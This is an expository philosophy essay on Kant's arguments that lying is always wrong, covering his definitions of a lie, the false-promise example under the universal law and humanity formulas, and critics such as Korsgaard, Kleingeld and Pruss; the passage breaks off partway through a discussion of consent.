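# Kant's arguments that lying is always wrong

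## What did Kant count as a lie, and how many arguments did he give against it?

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) was a Prussian philosopher who held that every lie is wrong, even one that would save a life. He made the claim most strongly in a short essay, *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797), which calls truthfulness in all declarations a "sacred unconditional command of reason". Kant was replying to the French writer Benjamin Constant, who had objected that such a rule would make it a crime to lie to a murderer asking about his intended victim. Kant accepted this consequence, at least when the person asked cannot avoid answering yes or no. His concern with truthfulness began earlier in his career, although some readers have attributed his position in the essay to old age and bad temper. Timmermann (2025), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on the essay,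 calls truthfulness "Kant's go-to duty", the example he used when he wrote about free will, education and the foundations of ethics.

Kant gave at least five arguments against lying. In 1785 he argued that a person who makes a false promise to get out of trouble acts on a principle that could not hold as a law for everyone, and also uses the person who believes the promise as a mere tool. In 1797 he added that speech exists to communicate thought, and that a liar turns it against this purpose. He also wrote that year that lying degrades the liar because it throws away the dignity of a moral being. In the reply to Constant, he argued that every lie weakens the general trust in declarations on which contracts, and the rights founded on them, depend.

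### Kant's writings on lying

Scholars cite Kant by the volume and page of the Academy Edition, the standard German edition of his collected works, so "6:429" means page 429 of volume 6. Most modern translations print these numbers in the margin. The main texts on lying are:

- Students' notes of his ethics lectures, which run from the early 1760s to the early 1790s (volume 27).
- The *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* of 1785 (volume 4), also available in English as Kant's *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*.
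- A 1796 essay on perpetual peace in philosophy (volume 8).
- *The Metaphysics of Morals* of 1797 (volume 6). Its first part, the Doctrine of Right, is about law, and its second part, the Doctrine of Virtue, is about ethics. The section on lying is at 6:429–431.
- The reply to Constant, also of 1797 (volume 8).

The lecture notes are weaker evidence of Kant's position than the other sources. Mahon (2003) points out in *Kant on Lies, Candour and Reticence* that Kant lectured from textbooks by Alexander Baumgarten and was not necessarily giving his own views.

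### Maxims, duties and the categorical imperative

Kant judged conduct by its maxim, the principle a person acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* breaks a maxim into three parts: an act, the kind of circumstance in which the person will do it, and the end the person means to achieve. A borrower's maxim might be "When I am short of money, I will promise to repay a loan, knowing I never will, in order to get the cash."

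Kant's supreme moral principle is the categorical imperative, which binds people whatever they want. A hypothetical imperative binds only someone who has set a certain end. Kant illustrates the difference with lying (4:441). "I ought not to lie if I want to maintain my honourable reputation" is hypothetical, so it does not bind a person who cares nothing for reputation. The categorical command not to lie holds even if the lie would bring no disgrace at all.

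Kant states the categorical imperative in several formulas, two of which matter here. Under the universal law formula, a person may act only on a maxim that he or she can at the same time will as a law for everyone. A man whose maxim is never to help others, for example, can imagine a world in which nobody helps anybody, but Kant thinks he cannot rationally will it, since he will sometimes need help himself. Under the humanity formula, a person must treat humanity, in himself and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. This still allows people to use one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a horse with a taxi driver. A traveller may use either to get somewhere, but must also treat the driver as an end.

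A perfect duty forbids or requires definite acts, whatever a person would prefer to do. Kant's standard example of a perfect duty to others is the duty not to make false promises. An imperfect duty leaves room for choice. For example, a person must help others sometimes and to some extent, but may decide whom and when.

Kant also separates duties of right, which a law could enforce from outside, from duties of virtue, which concern a person's own maxims and ends. A court can make a debtor repay a loan. It can also make a rich man hand over money for the poor, but it cannot make him adopt their happiness as one of his ends. Lying can violate both kinds of duty. In a footnote at 8:426, Kant says that his reply to Constant concerns only a duty of right and that the liar's duty to himself belongs to ethics.

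The ethical duty not to lie fits awkwardly into Kant's scheme. He writes at 6:390 that ethical duties are wide, meaning that they leave latitude, yet he lists lying among the violations of a perfect duty to oneself. Mahon notes the tension and simply assumes that the duty not to lie is narrow. Kant may partly resolve the tension at 6:383, where he reserves the name "duty of virtue", strictly speaking, for ends that people have a duty to adopt, and allows that other ethical duties concern only the form of the will.

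### Kant's definitions of a lie

At 6:429 Kant defines a lie as an "intentional untruth in the expression of one's thoughts", whether or not it harms anyone. He explains that jurists call an intentional untruth a lie only if it violates someone's right, but in ethics being harmless does not excuse it. In a letter that *Duty and Desolation* quotes, he likewise writes that a lie "may be harmless, but it is not on that account innocent". He also distinguishes lying from reticence in the letter, since a reticent person says nothing false but does not say everything.

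The 1797 essay (8:426) gives nearly the same definition of a lie, as an intentionally untrue declaration to another person. Kant again rejects the jurists' added requirement that the untruth injure somebody, which is a remnant of the older distinction between harmful and harmless falsehoods. In ethics he leaves harm out of the definition because it is irrelevant, but in the essay he leaves it out because he thinks every lie injures "mankind generally", even when it injures no individual. Someone who doubts that every lie injures mankind can still accept the ethical definition, but has good reason to restore the jurists' requirement to the legal one.

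Both definitions depend on the idea of a declaration. Timmermann traces Kant's use of the word to Baumgarten's *declaratio mentis*, in which a speaker reveals the content of his own mind. An actor speaking his lines declares nothing in this sense, so he isn't lying. In lectures of the 1770s, Kant had set a stricter condition, an "express declaration of my willingness to inform the other of my thought". Bacin (2022), in *Lying, Deception, and Dishonesty*, finds that condition unrealistic and argues that the later texts keep only its core, which is that speaker and hearer tacitly assume that the statement gives the speaker's thoughts. Bacin adds that a declaration need not use words, so a nod would presumably count.

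In the 1796 essay, Kant widens the class of lies in another way (8:421–422). He says a person can lie either by presenting as true what he knows to be untrue or by presenting as certain what he knows he is unsure of. A doctor who calls a diagnosis certain while doubting it tells the second kind of lie, even if the diagnosis is correct.

Kant thought the ban on lying was so basic to reason that in the *Groundwork* (4:389) he denies that the precept "Thou shalt not lie" is valid only for human beings. Timmermann considers this an overstatement, citing a passage in Kant's *Anthropology* about imaginary rational beings who could think only aloud. Such beings might have duties to help one another or to develop their talents, but a duty not to lie would not apply to them because they could not say anything except what they thought.

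### Truth and truthfulness

Since a declaration concerns the speaker's mind, a person can lie while saying something true. In Kant's reply to Constant, the householder tells the murderer that his friend is not at home. He believes his friend is inside, but the friend has slipped out unnoticed. The statement is true, yet Kant still calls it a lie, and he holds the householder responsible if the murderer then meets the friend outside and kills him. Conversely, a passer-by who mistakenly gives a stranger wrong directions is being truthful, because he believes what he says.

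Truthfulness, then, is agreement between what a person declares and what that person believes, and the duty requires nothing more. Constant had written that people owe the truth only to those who have a right to it. Kant calls the phrase "a right to truth" meaningless, because such a right would imply that a statement's truth depends on someone's will. In support, Mahon quotes the Kant scholar Heimo Hofmeister, who argues that because people err in judging the facts, nobody could guarantee fulfilling a duty always to tell the truth. A speaker can, however, always avoid saying what he disbelieves.

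The householder's accidentally true statement has troubled later writers. Frederick Siegler suggested that a statement perhaps has to be false to count as "telling a lie" but not to count as "lying". Mahon observes that, on this usage, the householder lies without telling a lie. Kant does not need the distinction, because on his definition whether a statement is a lie depends on whether the speaker believes it, not on whether it is true.

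### Three senses of "lie"

Mahon (2009), in *The Truth About Kant On Lies*, distinguishes three senses of "lie" in Kant's moral philosophy. The ethical sense is the broadest and includes lies that people tell themselves. The sense of right is narrower and covers every lie to another person, even to someone bent on harming the innocent. The juristic sense is the narrowest and covers only lies that harm particular other people.

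| Untruthful declaration | Ethical sense | Sense of right | Juristic sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| A borrower falsely promises a lender to repay | Lie | Lie | Lie |
| The householder gives the murderer a false answer | Lie | Lie | Not a lie |
| A man professes to himself a faith that he lacks | Lie | Not a lie | Not a lie |

Bacin thinks it somewhat misleading to speak of three senses. He reads Kant as having one concept of lying and judging it from two standpoints, ethical and legal, because moral laws apply differently in each. Kant's wording gives Mahon some support, since Kant says that the householder's answer is a lie, though not in the jurist's sense. On either reading, an argument from other people's rights does not apply to the man who professes a false faith to himself. Nor does an argument from harm to the person addressed cover the lie to the murderer, because Kant admits that the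 householder does not wrong him.

### Must a liar intend to deceive?

Lying is usually defined as involving an intention to deceive. Neither of Kant's two official definitions mentions this intention, and scholars disagree about whether he took it for granted. Mahon thinks that he did, and that a statement is a lie for Kant only if the speaker intends the hearer to believe it. Several passages support this reading. At 6:430 Kant remarks that a lie requires "a second person whom one intends to deceive". A page later he asks whether an untruth told merely to be polite, such as signing a letter "your obedient servant", counts as a lie, and comments, "No one is deceived by it". Lecture notes from the early 1790s likewise describe what ethics forbids as "knowing deception" (27:700).

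Bacin defends the opposite reading, partly on the basis of a case from the lectures of the 1770s. A thief who knows that a man has money asks whether he is carrying any. If the man stays silent, the thief will conclude that he is; if he says yes, the thief will take the money; if he says no, he lies. Bacin infers that Kant counts the denial as a lie even though the thief already knows the facts and cannot be deceived.

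The case does not support so strong a conclusion. A thief can know that a man has money without knowing that he is carrying it, and Kant goes on to call the lie a defensive measure, which it could hardly be if the thief were certain to disbelieve it. The notes also date from a period when Kant was still willing to excuse a lie told under force.

Kant's account of what makes lying wrong is better evidence. He classes lying as a violation of a duty to oneself, and in the reply to Constant he says the liar wrongs humanity in general. If the wrong lay in causing a false belief, the liar would wrong the person who came to hold it. Bacin can also explain the troublesome remark at 6:430. On this view, the "second person" is merely whoever the speaker addresses, and the deception concerns what the speaker thinks, regardless of the facts.

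Bacin then applies the definition to bald-faced lies, which everyone present can see through, using an example from the philosopher Thomas Carson. A student has copied from a crib sheet in an exam, and he knows that the dean never upholds a charge of cheating without a written confession. He tells the dean that he did not cheat. Even if he has no hope that the dean will believe him, he has declared something that he does not think, so he has lied by the definition at 6:429.

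Two parts of Bacin's reading conflict here. If a liar must at least intend to deceive his hearer about what he thinks, the student is not a liar, because the dean already knows what he thinks. The definition makes him a liar only if it is read without the remark at 6:430. Aquinas also combined a broad definition with a ban on every lie. As Mahon records, he held that the intention to express something false is enough for a lie, and that the intention to deceive is only "a kind of finishing touch". The combination is therefore less odd than some critics suppose when they say that a strict ban on lying needs a narrow definition.

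On the whole, the published definitions slightly favour Bacin's view. The student deceives nobody, so if he is lying, Kant's argument that a liar uses the person he deceives cannot explain what the student does wrong. Kant's argument that a liar degrades himself might still explain it.

### One proof for each duty

In the introduction to the Doctrine of Virtue, Kant gives a rule about moral proofs that fits poorly with his own practice. He says at 6:403 that a duty has only one ground, and that someone who offers two proofs of it either has no valid proof yet or has mistaken two duties for one. His example is a moralist who argues for truthfulness first from the harm that a lie does to other people, and then from the worthlessness of the liar. Kant replies that the argument from harm proves "a duty of benevolence, not one of truthfulness", since a duty against doing harm would allow harmless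 lies and rule out cruel truths.

Kant thinks a mathematical theorem can have several proofs, because a single object may have several properties that each lead to it. But he thinks that in ethics, combining several separate, insufficient proofs gives neither certainty nor even probability, and he calls this a rhetorician's device. He does allow a series of considerations that follow from one another and end in a sufficient reason.

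Kant could answer that his five arguments support different duties. Bacin (2013), in *The Perfect Duty to Oneself Merely as a Moral Being*, observes that the *Groundwork* treats lying only as a way of acting towards others, and that Kant did not develop the idea that lying wrongs the liar until the Doctrine of Virtue. Kant's reply to Constant concerns a duty of right. Some of the arguments might also be steps in a single proof.

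Readers can judge the arguments separately without accepting Kant's rule. In most fields, several fallible arguments make a conclusion more likely, but only if they all support the same conclusion, and it isn't obvious that Kant's do. Timmermann notes that Kant illustrates the categorical imperative in the *Groundwork* with the lying promise, not with lying as such. Proving that nobody may borrow money on a false promise does not by itself prove it wrong for the householder to lie to a murderer, or for the student to deny what the dean already knows.

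## Does a lying maxim defeat itself when everyone acts on it?

Kant's best-known argument about lying applies the universal law formula to a man who borrows money on a promise he does not mean to keep. The argument appears twice in the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, first at 4:402–403, where Kant presents it as something ordinary people already understand, and again at 4:422, where he uses it as one of four worked examples.

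### The false promise

In the earlier passage, a man in difficulty asks whether he may make a promise that he intends to break. Kant first says that doing so would often be prudent, although the lie might later cause the man more trouble than it spares him, especially if people stop trusting him. A cautious man might therefore make a habit of promising honestly. But Kant holds that being truthful out of worry about the consequences is quite different from being truthful from duty. To find out what duty requires, the man should ask whether he could accept a law that let anyone in difficulty make an untruthful promise. He then notices that he can will the lie but not the law, because under the law nobody would believe what he said about his future conduct, and so there would be no promises.

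The later passage is about a loan, and it is easier to set out in steps:

1. The man states his maxim. When he believes himself short of money, he will borrow some and promise to repay it, although he knows that he never will.
2. He turns the maxim into a law of nature, under which everyone who believes himself in need makes such promises.
3. He works out what would follow. Nobody would believe a promise to repay, and lenders would laugh at it as "vain pretense".
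4. He compares the law with his maxim. The law would make impossible both the promise and the end he had in making it, so the maxim cannot hold as a law and still agree with itself.

Kant says at 4:424 that a maxim can fail in two ways. Some maxims cannot even be thought as universal laws, and acting on them violates a strict duty. Others, such as the maxim of never helping anyone, can be thought as universal laws but not willed as such. Kant puts the false promise in the first group.

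One false promise would not bring about the world described in step 3, and Kant does not suggest that it would. He writes that the maxim is wrong "not for the sake of any disadvantage" to the liar or anyone else, but because it cannot belong to a possible system of universal law. John Stuart Mill thought that Kant had failed to find any contradiction, and had shown only that nobody would choose the consequences of everyone behaving this way. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, replies that Mill's interpretation gives no meaning to Kant's word "contradiction". Defining a rational person as someone who opposes undesirable consequences could give the word a meaning, but it would make the argument circular, since Kant is trying to establish that kind of connection between reason and morality.

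One remark in the earlier passage does support Mill. Kant says that if people were rash enough to believe the liar, they would lie to him in return. That would be a disadvantage, not a contradiction, and Kant omits the remark at 4:422. Step 3 still depends on facts about people, since Kant assumes that lenders want their money back and know how borrowers behave. But the man uses these facts only to work out whether his promise could exist or succeed under the law. He does not have to judge whether a world without credit would be worse to live in.

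Kant thinks the liar contradicts himself when he tries to will his maxim for everyone, not simply by lying, since in the actual world the lie may work. Korsgaard describes trying to will the maxim for everyone as a way of testing whether the liar's reason for acting is sufficient, because a sufficient reason would hold for anyone in his position.

### Where is the contradiction?

In an essay of 1803, Hegel objected to a similar example, in which a man considers keeping money that someone has deposited with him. He argued that if everyone did this there would be no deposits, but that a world without deposits is not contradictory. He concluded that Kant had assumed that there ought to be deposits, or more generally property. The objection applies equally to promises. Kant's defenders answer that the contradiction lies somewhere other than in a world without promises, but they disagree about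 where.

On the logical reading, the man tries to imagine a world in which everyone in need makes false promises to repay, and in which there are also no promises to repay. There would be none because a promise needs someone to accept it, and no one would accept these. This reading answers Hegel, and it fits Kant's language, since he says that the maxim would "destroy itself" and that such maxims cannot be thought as laws.

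Korsgaard's main objection is that the reading works only for actions that depend on a practice. Promising exists only while people generally follow its rules, but killing doesn't depend on rules. She imagines a mother who kills babies that cry more than average at night so that she can sleep. Every mother could do this without making killing impossible. The philosopher Paul Dietrichson, discussing a similar case, proposed that we can conceive of such a maxim as a law but cannot will it as one. Korsgaard replies that this would wrongly group the duty not to kill a child with duties that leave people some latitude and that no court can enforce.

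Korsgaard's own interpretation is the practical reading, on which the borrower would frustrate his own purpose. She starts from Kant's view that someone who wills an end, rather than merely wishing for it, regards himself as the cause that will bring it about, and so already wills the necessary means. The borrower relies on the rule "if you want ready cash, make a false promise". In a world where everyone follows his maxim, that rule is false, because false promises no longer produce cash. He therefore wills to get cash by making a false promise and also wills a world in which he can't get it that way.

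On this reading, the borrower seems unfair because his method works only if most people do not use it. The reading also answers Hegel more neatly, without assuming that promises are valuable, because the borrower himself needs people to accept promises for his plan to work. It also answers the British philosopher F. H. Bradley, who had argued that "succour the poor" fails Kant's test because if everyone did it, there would be no poor left to help. Someone who gives to the poor wants to relieve poverty, so a world without it does not frustrate their purpose.

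Korsgaard can also explain why some violent acts are wrong. A man who murders a rival to get a job could not keep the job securely if everyone did the same. She admits that killing from hatred or revenge is harder to explain, because such a killer wants only an immediate result, which universal killing would not prevent. Stapleford (2007) argues in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative* that Korsgaard's practical reading is less faithful to Kant's text than the logical one. The sentence at 4:422 doesn't settle this, because Kant says there that the law would make both "the promise", which suits the logical reading, and "the end", which suits Korsgaard's, impossible.

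Kant's formula of universal law requires a person to act only on a maxim he can *at the same time* will as a universal law. Kleingeld (2017), in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, observes that most summaries drop "at the same time", and she makes the phrase central. In her view, the borrower must be able to will both that the maxim be his own and that it be a law for everyone. He wills that he get money by a false promise. In willing the law, he also wills that nobody get money that way, because the law makes it impossible. This is a contradiction in the ordinary sense, between willing something and willing its opposite. Kleingeld compares him to a person who wills that he eat chocolate and also that nobody eat chocolate.

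Kleingeld finds support in Kant's notes from around 1764–65, where he describes theft as willing something from a private standpoint while rejecting it from a public one. She also points out that if false promising were a universal law, promising would become impossible immediately, rather than gradually as lies reduced trust, as is commonly thought. According to the notes of Kant's lectures on natural law, he assumed that everyone in the imagined world knows this law, and if both parties know that a promise will not be kept, they cannot make a real promise.

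Several critics have called Kleingeld's contradiction superfluous in the false-promise example, because a maxim that cannot even be thought as a law has already failed. In *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation*, Kleingeld (2023) compares such a maxim to a learner who cannot start the engine at his driving test. The examiner can fail him at once, but he has failed the driving test, not a separate test of starting engines. The comparison shows how the inconceivable law fits into Kant's single formula. It does not make her contradiction an independent reason against the false promise, because the two volitions conflict only once it is clear that the law would make the lie impossible.

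In *A tale of two conflicts*, Timmermann agrees with Kleingeld that the words "at the same time" matter. But he denies that they take the test outside the imagined world, because the agent must be seen as part of that world. He concludes that there are two conflicts, one that arises because the maxim cannot be universal and another within the will.

Kleingeld's approach also has trouble with killing. She now holds that a maxim can fail if willing it as a law conflicts with willing the means to one's actual and possible future ends, and a law of killing noisy infants might well fail in that way. But she also holds that a maxim that fails at the first stage of the test violates a perfect duty, while one that fails only at the second violates an imperfect duty. A maxim of killing that failed only at the second stage would therefore violate an imperfect duty, which is the result Korsgaard objected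 to in Dietrichson.

The choice between the three readings matters less for lying than for killing, because all three rely on step 3, where the law means that nobody believes the promise. A lie that people would still believe even if everyone in the liar's position told it would pass at least the test of whether its maxim can be thought as a law, on any of the three readings.

### A lender's arithmetic

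An example shows when step 3 holds. Suppose a lender lends 100 to each borrower, who promises to pay back 110 a year later. Honest borrowers always repay and liars never do. About 91% of borrowers must repay for the lender to break even, because 91% of 110 is about 100.

| Share of borrowers who lie | Average repayment on a loan of 100 | Result for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 107.80 | Profit |
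| 9% | 100.10 | Breaks even |
| 30% | 77.00 | Loss |
| 100% | 0 | Loses everything |

On these terms, lending collapses if 30% of borrowers lie but survives if 2% do. The lender could charge more, but if 30% lie, he would have to charge about 143 on each loan to break even. Many honest borrowers would refuse to pay that, but the liars would not mind, because they never repay.

Kant's own example does not require this calculation. His maxim applies to everyone who believes himself short of money, and a lender can assume this describes nearly everyone who asks for a loan. Almost all borrowers would then be lying, and the lender would know it.

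The result changes if the maxim is narrower. Suppose that a man's maxim is to borrow on a false promise when he is about to leave the country for good, and that 2% of borrowers are in this position. If all of them lie, the lender still collects 107.80 on an average loan and goes on lending. Promising survives and each emigrant gets his money, so the man can will both that he lie and that every emigrant lie. This holds even though everyone knows the law, because the lender cannot tell which of his customers are emigrants.

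If the lender could recognise emigrants, perhaps because they had to show an exit permit when they borrowed, he would turn them away. The maxim would then fail, even though the same 2% of borrowers would be lying. The outcome depends on how many people share the liar's circumstances and whether the person he lies to can identify them. Neither seems to affect whether the lie is wrong, since a fraud is no more acceptable when few people could commit it or when the victim cannot recognise them.

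### Tailored maxims

Critics of Kant have long suspected that anyone could pass his test by adding enough detail to a maxim. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, gives the example "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money". Few people have that name, so their lies would not damage anyone's trust. Pruss (2000), in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, imagines a man who plans to murder a neighbour for playing the piano at night. His supposed maxim is to murder all noisy pianists who live in south-facing third-floor flats, trained as accountants and are 181.223904 cm tall.

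Pruss answers that people cannot choose their maxims at will. The neighbour's height has nothing to do with why the man wants to kill him, so it is not part of his maxim. Korsgaard makes a similar point about a case Dietrichson discussed, in which a mother's maxim is to kill any baby weighing less than six pounds. Low weight is not recognisable as a reason to kill a baby, so this cannot be her whole maxim. Singh accepts that something must exclude irrelevant circumstances, but regards the difficulty of saying which ones are relevant as a limitation of her system.

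This reply answers the cases of John Doe and the pianist, but not the emigrant's, because his departure is part of his reason for lying. He would not make the false promise if he were staying within the lender's reach.

A defender of Kant might say that leaving the country is only the emigrant's way of avoiding the debt, and that his real principle is broader, perhaps to borrow on false promises whenever the lender can't make him pay. This principle would cover more borrowers. The lender would stop lending if they made up more than about 9% of all borrowers, so the verdict would still depend on how many there are.

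Korsgaard's remark about exceptions better explains what the emigrant does wrong. His lie works because the other borrowers are honest, so he takes advantage of them. But this judgment depends on comparing him with borrowers in general, while applying the formula to his actual maxim means comparing him only with other emigrants. To get the verdict Kant wanted, we must first decide which people count as being in the liar's position, and the formula gives no way to do this. The humanity formula does not require this decision, because under it the lie is wrong for how it treats the lender.

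### From false promises to other lies

Kant's example is a lying promise, and some philosophers deny that a lying promise is a lie. They reason that a liar must assert something, whereas a person who makes a promise commits himself to an action without asserting anything. J. L. Austin, for example, thought that a promise made in bad faith was deceitful and no doubt wrong, but "not a lie or a misstatement".

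In *Kant and the King*, Sorensen and Proops point out that Kant avoids the problem because he defines a lie as a kind of declaration and counts promises as declarations. They also argue, without relying on Kant's vocabulary, that a man who promises not to drink also predicts that he will not drink, which is why a friend would insult him by replying, "Good, but will you drink?" If the man does not believe the prediction, he is lying. They cite research by Neri Marsili in which almost everyone agreed that a woman lies if she promises not to drink while neither intending nor expecting to keep her word.

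Lying promises are therefore lies, but most lies are not promises, so the argument still has to be extended to other lies. The logical reading does not extend well, because a promise has to be accepted to count as a promise, while a statement is still a statement if nobody believes it. If everyone lied about their age, people could still make false statements about it.

The practical reading does better because it tests whether the lie would still work. In *The Right to Lie*, Korsgaard (1986) argues that lying in general could not be the universal method of achieving anything. Lies usually work by deceiving people, and people believe what they hear in a given setting because speakers there mostly say what they think. If everyone lied about their age, nobody would gain by it. Korsgaard makes an exception for jokes, which can amuse listeners who know they may be untrue.

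Some polite lies also still work when everyone knows that people tell them. Suppose every dinner guest praises the food, whatever it tastes like. Hosts will learn nothing from the praise, so a guest who wants his host to believe the meal was good will fail. A guest who only wants to avoid giving offence may succeed, because saying nothing would still be rude. Whether insincere praise passes the test of the universal law formula therefore depends on the guest's purpose. If Bacin is right that a lie needs no intention to deceive the hearer about the facts, such praise could be a lie even where everyone discounts it, and the formula would then permit some lies.

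### A machine-checked proof about lies and jokes

Singh turned Korsgaard's treatment of lies and jokes into a formal proof and had a computer check it, as a step towards machines that can reason about ethics. She used Isabelle, a program that constructs and verifies proofs, together with a logic for statements about what is obligatory in a given context. She writes the three parts of a maxim as (C, A, G), read as "In circumstances C, do act A for goal G". The main definitions are:

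- A person wills a maxim if he does A whenever C holds.
- A maxim is effective for a person if its goal comes about exactly when he wills it.
- A maxim is not universalizable if it stops being effective when everyone wills it.

Singh then adds the universal law formula as an axiom, which states that any properly formed maxim that is not universalizable is prohibited. The computer found a counterexample showing that the formula does not follow from the underlying logic, so she had to add it. The computer also found a model in which the logic and the axiom are both true, so they are consistent.

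For the proof, Singh also defines a maxim of lying as one whose act is knowingly uttering a falsehood and whose goal requires someone to believe it. She assumes a "convention of trust", which means that if everyone utters a certain statement as a falsehood, nobody believes it. If everyone wills the maxim, everyone utters the falsehood, so nobody believes it and the goal fails. A maxim whose goal fails in this way is not universalizable, and is therefore prohibited under the axiom. A joke differs only in that its goal does not require anyone to believe the falsehood, and the computer proves that joking is permissible.

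The proof shows that these conclusions follow from the axiom, the definitions and the convention of trust, but not that the convention is true of human beings. Singh considers the convention uncontroversial, and it probably is for a case in which everyone lies. But it does not specify what people believe when only some speakers lie, and the proof covers only worlds in which the maxim's circumstances hold. The proof therefore does not apply to the emigrants, who are 2% of borrowers.

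Singh's definitions also classify falsehoods differently from Kant's. The student who denies cheating to a dean who already knows the truth does not need to be believed, since he only wants to avoid a written confession. In Singh's system his denial counts as a joke and is permissible, although it is a lie by Kant's definition at 6:429. The proof covers lies that aim to deceive, which the practical reading could already explain.

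### The murderer who hides his purpose

In her 1985 article, Korsgaard wrote that Kant's theory is least plausible when other people have already introduced evil into a situation, as with the murderer at the door. The following year she argued that the universal law formula permits the lie, provided that the murderer conceals what he is doing. He comes to the door with an innocent-sounding question, but the householder has found out that he means to kill her friend. If everyone lied in these circumstances, the lie would still work. Even if the murderer knew that people lie to murderers, he would believe the householder because he thinks that she has not recognised him as one.

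Korsgaard confirms the result with a test from Kant's political writing, which a maxim passes if a person could announce it in advance without defeating its purpose. A householder could announce that she lies to murderers, and a murderer who thought his purpose was hidden would still trust her answer. But if murderers usually identified themselves, they would expect lies, and the lie might fail. Korsgaard therefore limits her conclusion to the murderer who conceals his purpose. She also holds that the humanity formula forbids the lie whether or not he conceals it, and she uses the disagreement between the formulas to argue for a two-level theory with special principles for dealing with evil.

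Singh's system also proves that this lie is permissible, but the proof adds little support. Singh supplied assumptions about what the murderer would believe, modelled on Korsgaard's argument, but the proof holds without them. It therefore does not depend on whether the murderer would be deceived, which is the point at issue.

Korsgaard has misdescribed the maxim, objects Pruss, who takes it to be "lie to murderers". If this were a universal law, the murderer could infer that the householder will lie to him, since everyone lies to murderers and he knows from his own intentions that he is one. Korsgaard's result needs the maxim "lie to people you *believe* are murderers", because the murderer's belief that he is unrecognised matters only under that maxim.

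Pruss gives several arguments for leaving the agent's beliefs out of the maxim. Someone who values learning from the wise has the principle "learn from the wise", not "learn from people you think are wise". A philanthropist who wants to support good scientists would be grateful to anyone who stopped her from funding a quack, which suggests that her principle is about good scientists, not people she believes are good scientists.

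He also describes a drug that cures one disease but kills patients who have a similar-looking one. A doctor who knows that her patient has the first disease may prescribe it. But if all doctors prescribed it whenever they *thought* they knew a patient had the first disease, so many patients would die that this would defeat her purpose of making humankind happier. Adding the doctor's belief to the maxim makes a permissible act fail the test. But this example depends on the purpose Pruss gives the doctor. If she only wants to cure the patient in front of her, other doctors' mistakes do not defeat her purpose.

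Kant's text supports Korsgaard on this point. The borrower's maxim at 4:422 begins "If I believe myself to be in pecuniary distress", and the corresponding law covers everyone who believes himself to be in distress. Pruss allows that some maxims mention beliefs, but the borrower's is the one lying maxim that Kant universalizes in detail. Pruss's version also implies a strange world in which householders lie to every murderer, including those they have no reason to suspect. He accepts this because he takes a universal law to be a law of nature, so that people in the imagined world need only do what the maxim says and need not be acting on it. But if the test is supposed to show what would happen if everyone adopted the householder's principle, it should assume only the knowledge that people who adopted that principle would have.

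Even if Korsgaard describes the maxim correctly, her argument permits too much. The lie passes because the person deceived does not know that the maxim applies to him. The same reasoning would permit a swindler's maxim of lying for money to people he has secretly found to be gullible. Gullible people seldom know that they are gullible, so they would go on believing swindlers even if every swindler acted on this maxim. Korsgaard says that the murderer has put himself in a morally unprotected position by his own deception, whereas the swindler's victims have not. This is a good reason to treat the cases differently, but it does not depend on whether the lie would still work if everyone told it.

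Korsgaard's argument also does not cover some of the cases in which people are most confident that lying is right. In *Lying, Deception and Kant*, Pruss (2001) mentions a householder who is hiding Jews when the Gestapo come to the door. The Gestapo know that everyone knows what they intend, so if everyone acted on the maxim, they would expect a lie, and the maxim fails.

Pruss also objects that the formula does not distinguish lying from other kinds of deception. He imagines a woman fleeing a murderer. She leaves footprints and a handkerchief on one road and takes the other. In another example, a woman in hiding props her hat on a stick to draw the murderer's fire. If everyone did these things, murderers would stop trusting footprints and hats, so both maxims fail for the same reason as a lying maxim. Yet most people think neither woman does anything wrong. According to Pruss, the difference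 is that a liar invites another person's trust and betrays it in the same act, while a person who leaves false footprints invites nobody's trust.

His criticism is sound if the test is whether a deception would still work. On the logical reading, the false footprints would pass, because making footprints does not depend on a practice that universal deceit could destroy. But a false answer to the murderer's question would also pass, since people can make statements even when nobody believes them.

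## Does a lie use the person deceived merely as a means?

Kant's second argument against the false promise concerns what the borrower does to the lender, so it does not depend on how many other people lie. It applies the humanity formula, which forbids treating humanity merely as a means. By "humanity" Kant means the capacity to set ends and choose means to them. He thinks that a being with this capacity, unlike a tool, has a worth that does not depend on how useful it is to anyone.

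### What the lender cannot do

In the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (4:429–430), Kant makes two claims about the person who receives the promise. That person "cannot possibly be in harmony with my way of conducting myself toward him". Nor can he "contain in himself the end of this action". The argument runs as follows:

1. The borrower needs the lender's decision to get the money, so he uses the lender as a means.
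2. The lender cannot agree to the way the borrower is treating him.
3. The lender cannot share the end of the borrower's action.
4. Using a person in a way that he cannot agree to, for an end that he cannot share, is using him merely as a means.
5. The humanity formula forbids this, so the false promise is wrong.

Kant does not explain why the lender cannot agree, but a footnote shows that he is not asking what the lender would like. There he denies that "do not do to others what you do not want done to yourself" could be a basic moral principle, partly because a criminal could use it to argue against the judge who punishes him. The criminal's dislike of prison does not show that the judge wrongs him, so the lender's dislike of losing money cannot be all that makes the false promise wrong.

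Allen Wood, the translator, adds that for Kant a promise involves a "united will" of the person who makes it and the person who receives it. This may explain why a lender cannot join in a false promise, but it would not explain what is wrong with other lies.

### An honest purchase and a fraud

When a woman buys a used car, she uses the seller to get the car, and he uses her to get money. Neither treats the other merely as a means, since each knows what the other is doing and can refuse the deal.

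Now suppose that the seller has wound the odometer back from 180,000 kilometres to 60,000. The buyer still pays willingly, but she has decided to buy a car that has done 60,000 kilometres and has made no decision about the car she is actually getting.

Many people would say that the buyer consented even though she was deceived. In *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers examined ordinary intuitions in over two dozen scenarios and found that most laypeople think consent is compatible with fraud. This counts against the claim that deception rules out consent in the everyday sense of the word. But Kant's argument does not need the word, because whether or not the buyer "consented", she had no chance to decide whether to pay 3,000 for a car that had done 180,000 kilometres.

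### Actual, hypothetical and possible consent

Philosophers who explain "merely" in terms of consent disagree about which kind of consent matters. Suppose a lender is fond of the borrower and would have given him the money if he had asked. Instead, the borrower falsely promises to repay it.

- **Actual consent** is agreement that a person really gives. The lender agreed to a loan, but never to a gift.
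- **Hypothetical consent** is agreement that a person would give, or would have good reason to give, if asked. This lender would have agreed to a gift.
- **Possible consent** is agreement that a person is in a position to give. The lie left the lender no opportunity to accept or refuse the idea of a gift.
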